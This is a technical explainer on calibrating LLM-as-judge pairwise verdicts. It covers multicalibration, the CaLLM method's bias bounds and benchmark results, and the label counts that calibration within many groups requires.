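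Random groups are more informative because their shares vary by chance. A group of ten might contain six positive items, and a classifier that got every item wrong would predict four. Yu and colleagues calculate how much this variation helps, assuming that the items are independent and the classifier predicts the right share of positives on average. By their formula, a classifier that mislabels 20% of items would match the exact share in only 29% of groups of ten. To match it in 90% of groups, the classifier could mislabel only 1% of items.

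Showing every pair in both orders removes this advantage, because the first answer is then better in exactly half of the presentations on every topic.

Accurate group averages are also weak evidence that individual scores are accurate. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each label is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the prediction is always 1/2. The mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, on individual items, but 1/(12k) on the averages of random groups of k items, because high and low labels cancel. With groups of 100, the error is about 0.0008, although the predictions contain no information about any item.

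Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough random groups of size k, the squared error on items is very likely to be at most 16k times the squared error on the group averages. Their example shows that some growth with k is unavoidable. To guarantee a squared error of 0.01 on items with groups of 100, a developer would need a squared error of about 0.000006 on the averages, or a typical gap of 0.0025.

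The loss was also large in one of the tests on synthetic data, where a model trained on group averages had a squared error on individual items of 0.65 with groups of 8 and 10.35 with groups of 256. Adding individually labelled items from a somewhat different population reduced the error for groups of 256 only to 8.48.

### Correcting one group at a time

A developer who has labels for individual items can check many more groups, including groups that overlap. With these labels, the developer can aim for multicalibration, which is calibration within every chosen group at once. The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed works roughly as follows:

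1. Start with any set of scores, such as 50% for every item or the judge's own probabilities.
2. Sort the items in each group into bands by their current scores.
3. Find a group and a band in which the average label differs from the average score by more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Add the difference to all the scores in that group and band, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no such difference remains.

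Suppose a judge gives 120 verdicts, each with 70% confidence, and 84 of them are right. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall. The developer checks two groups of 60 verdicts, those that favor the longer answer and those that favor an answer from the judge's own model family. Thirty verdicts are in both groups.

| | Longer answer only | Both | Own family only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
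| Correct verdicts | 21 (70%) | 12 (40%) | 21 (70%) | 30 (100%) |
| Confidence at the start | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After the first correction | 55% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| After the second correction | 55% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| After the third correction | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |

The judge is right on 33 of its 60 verdicts for longer answers, so the first correction lowers their confidence to 55%. This is too low for the verdicts in the first column and still too high for those in the second. Only 40% of the own-family verdicts now at 55% confidence are right, so the second correction lowers their confidence again. The longer-answer verdicts still at 55% are right 70% of the time, so the third correction restores their original confidence.

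The problem was in the overlap, which the developer had not listed as a group. The algorithm found it because the first correction moved some own-family verdicts into a different band from the rest. A confidence of 40% means the other answer is more likely to be better. If the judge switches those 30 verdicts, it gets 18 of them right instead of 12, and its total number of correct verdicts rises from 84 to 90.

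The last column never changes because its 30 verdicts belong to neither group, even though the judge is right on all of them. Adding a group that contains all the verdicts would lead the algorithm to correct that column too.

### Why the corrections come to an end

Correcting one group can make another group worse, as the first step in the example did, so one might worry that the algorithm would go round in circles. It can't, because every correction lowers the total squared error. Suppose a group and band contain n items with labels y and scores x, and the average of y − x is δ. Adding δ to each score changes the total squared error by

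Σ(y − x − δ)² − Σ(y − x)² = −2δ Σ(y − x) + nδ² = −2nδ² + nδ² = −nδ².

The first correction in the example changes 60 scores by 0.15, so it lowers the total squared error by 60 × 0.15² = 1.35. The other two each lower it by 0.675. Over the 120 verdicts, the average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.1875.

Squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop making corrections. If it starts at 50% for every item, the average squared error is 0.25. If it corrects only gaps of at least 10 points in cells with at least 5% of the items, each correction lowers the average by at least 0.0005, so there can be at most 500 corrections.

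For the same reason, multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions worse, whereas requiring equal error rates across groups may do so. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can multicalibrate any existing predictor with almost no loss of accuracy, measured by squared error. If the process changes the predictions a lot, they must have become more accurate.

These guarantees would fail on new items if the algorithm overfitted a small labelled sample. The risk is higher than usual because each correction changes the bands, so the labels influence which cells the algorithm examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit how much the algorithm can learn from the sample. It submits its current average for a cell and receives a number back only if that average is clearly wrong. They also add noise to the replies, a technique from privacy research, for further protection.

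### From embeddings to groups

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies multicalibration to pairwise judges with a method called CaLLM. The judge outputs its confidence that the first answer is better. A language model converts each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its content. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other, compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers, and appends the judge's confidence. MCGrad, a multicalibration program that uses decision trees, then uses these numbers to look for groups of labelled pairs where the confidence is too high or too low.

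The developer therefore doesn't have to list the groups. This raises the question of whether the calibrator can correct a bias in a group it can't see. For any group, the paper proves that

bias ≤ the largest value, over all confidence bands, of [ατ + b(λφ + χψ)] / s.

Here b is the share of all pairs that fall in the band, and s is the share that fall in both the band and the group. Bias again means the largest gap in any band between probability and human preference rate. The numerator has three parts:

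- ατ is the error that remains in the groups the calibrator can see. The tolerance is α, and τ adjusts it for chance variation.
- λφ covers what the embeddings leave out. λ measures the missing information about the judge's errors, and φ the missing information about who belongs to the group.
- χψ covers what the embeddings contain but the calibrator hasn't fully used. χ measures errors that are still visible, and ψ how poorly the calibrator approximates the visible part of group membership.

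Because λφ and χψ are products, only one factor in each needs to be small. The calibrator doesn't need to recognise a group if it can recognise the judge's mistakes another way. This seems to have happened with position bias on PKU, a set of answers to safety-related questions. Decision trees correctly identified a pair's position group only 50% of the time, no better than chance, but CaLLM still reduced the measured bias from 12.3% to 2.8%.

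Dividing by s weakens the limit for rare groups. If the numerator is 0.005, the bias can be at most one percentage point when the group and band contain half of all pairs, but up to 25 points when they contain 2%.

### A biased group that calibration can't find

The paper proves that the λφ term can't be removed from the bound, using a judge that always assigns a 50% probability to the first answer being better. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are about poetry, and the first answer is better in all 20 of those and in 30 of the other 80. The first answer is then better in exactly half of the pairs, so the judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probability is 50 points too low on poetry.

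Now suppose the embeddings are the same for every pair. A calibrator that uses only the embeddings and the judge's confidence can't separate poetry from the rest, however many labels we give it. Here λφ is 0.1, b is 1 and s is 0.2. The other terms are zero, so the bound is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, or 50 points, which equals the bias.

If the developer identifies the pairs about poetry for the calibrator, φ and ψ become zero and only ατ/s remains. In the tests, naming the documented groups helped most with length, reducing the remaining length bias on PKU from 5.6% to 2.8%.

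### When accuracy improves

Better probabilities improve accuracy only if they change some verdicts. If f is the new probability that the first answer is better, the paper proves that

change in accuracy ≥ average of |2f − 1| × (1 if the verdict changed, 0 if not) − 2α(τ₁ + τ₂).

If a new verdict has a 60% chance of being right, the old one had a 40% chance, so switching gains 20 percentage points on average, which is |2f − 1| = 0.2. In the example with 120 verdicts, a quarter of the verdicts switch, each with a 60% chance of being right. The expected gain is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 6 of the 120 verdicts, which matches the rise from 84 to 90 correct.

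The last term allows for approximate calibration, and τ₁ and τ₂ play the same role in it as τ did before. If the new 60% is really 45%, switching lowers accuracy. Accuracy is certain to improve when the average gain is larger than this term. The result also requires the new probabilities to be calibrated separately among pairs where the judge originally picked the first answer and pairs where it picked the second. A correction that flips verdicts to reach an even split has no such safeguard.

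### Tests on five datasets

The researchers tested CaLLM with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The labels were human preferences, except in RewardBench, where people had verified which answer was correct. The researchers trained CaLLM on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping all pairs with the same question on the same side of the split.

To measure bias, they sorted the pairs in each group by the judge's probability, kept a running total of the differences between label and probability, and took the range of that total. The figures below show this bias as a percentage, before and after CaLLM. Arena and PPE contain votes from chatbot users. PKU has no usable family groups.

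| Dataset | Pairs | Position bias | Length bias | Family bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | – | 63 → 69 |
| Arena | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 | 63 → 68 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 | 64 → 67 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 | 86 → 93 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 | 79 → 81 |

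CaLLM reduced bias by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, and raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average. But it hardly affected family bias on MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, where it had about 570 labelled pairs to learn from. Swap averaging left less family bias there (10.5%).

The paper compared CaLLM with swap averaging, CalibraEval, length control and PORTIA, which splits two answers into pieces and interleaves them in a single prompt. CaLLM had the lowest bias in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and the three exceptions were all on the two smallest datasets. Among the other methods, the best median reduction was about 36% for position bias, 22% for length bias and 31% for family bias. Choosing the most accurate of these methods for each dataset would give an average accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 75.6% for CaLLM.

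### Labels or groups?

This comparison favours CaLLM, because it learns from thousands of human labels, while the competing methods use labels only to tune a few settings, if at all. Platt scaling is a fairer baseline, because it uses the same labels to fit one curve to all the scores, regardless of group. The paper also reports results for two other multicalibration methods, one based on regression and one on binning. Both define their groups by clustering the embeddings of whole comparisons.

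The median reductions for these three methods follow from the paper's detailed results:

| Method | Uses groups | Position | Length | Family | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | – | 71.0% |
| Platt scaling | No | 57% | 21% | 37% | 72.4% |
| Regression within clusters | Yes | 65% | 21% | 36% | 72.6% |
| Binning within clusters | Yes | 62% | 25% | 38% | 72.4% |
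| CaLLM | Yes | 64% | 60% | 46% | 75.6% |

Labels alone account for most of the reduction in position bias. Platt scaling reduced length bias only about a third as much as CaLLM did, so CaLLM's way of finding groups seems to matter much more there. The grouping method also accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, since Platt scaling added 1.4 points and CaLLM another 3.2.

Even the 1.4-point gain may not come from better calibration. Temperature scaling normally just makes probabilities more or less extreme, so it should not move any of them across 50%. But it had the same average accuracy as Platt scaling, so part of the gain may come from how the experiment treated scores of exactly 50%.

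The two clustering methods were about as accurate as Platt scaling, so using groups alone wasn't enough. The paper's explanation for length is that clusters of whole comparisons are unlikely to capture how two answers compare in length. CaLLM instead uses the difference between the answers.

The gain in accuracy may have another explanation. A program trained on thousands of human preferences and given the difference between two answers can learn to predict those preferences directly, so CaLLM may be partly a new judge rather than a correction of the old one. Testing the same decision trees without the original judge's confidence would show how much the judge still contributes, but the paper doesn't do this. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants better verdicts, but it affects how much of the improvement one can credit to removing bias.

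CaLLM can work without access to the judge's internal workings. With embeddings from a small separate model, average accuracy was still 74.6%, although length bias was higher on all five datasets. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge, CaLLM had the lowest bias in 10 of 12 comparisons. Across 1,000 unnamed groups generated from the embeddings, it reduced the largest error by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for swap averaging.

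### Missing groups and biased labels

Developers can't rely on CaLLM to protect a group that is absent from the labelled data. If a company releases a new family of models after the developer collects the labels, the judge may treat the new models' answers differently in ways that the old pairs don't reveal. The paper also warns that low calibration error within groups doesn't guarantee fairness, and recommends keeping human oversight where the stakes are high.

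CaLLM can't correct biased labels either, because a judge that reproduces the raters' bias is still calibrated within every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration addresses discrimination introduced while learning from data, not unfairness already in the data.

### The cost of smaller groups

Calibration within many groups also takes more labels than calibration overall. For overall calibration, a developer can simply predict the average label for every item, so the only task is to estimate that average. To get the error below ε, this takes about 1/ε² labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the requirement is about 1/ε³. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the growth looks like this:

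| Allowed error | Overall calibration | Calibration in many groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 400 | 8,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The actual label counts could be much higher or lower, but halving the allowed error multiplies them by about eight instead of four. The proof uses groups chosen so that a predictor calibrated in all of them must also be close to the true probability for each kind of item. A developer can therefore learn a lot about individual items from group averages, but only with enough labels to estimate those probabilities.

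With a small, fixed set of groups, the number of labels needed grows more slowly as the allowed error shrinks. Three overlapping groups divide the items into at most eight cells, and the developer can estimate the average in each. But ten groups can create 1,024 cells, and estimating each average to within 5 points would take hundreds of thousands of labels by the same rough count.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid very small groups by requiring each group to contain a minimum share of the population. Their bound on the number of labels needed grows only slowly as groups are added, but halving the minimum share multiplies it by about 2.8.

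The margin of error for the human preference rate in a single cell is about 10 percentage points with 100 labelled pairs and about 20 with 25. One labelled pair gives almost no information about how the judge will do on similar pairs, and the developer no longer needs the judge for that pair because a person has already decided it.
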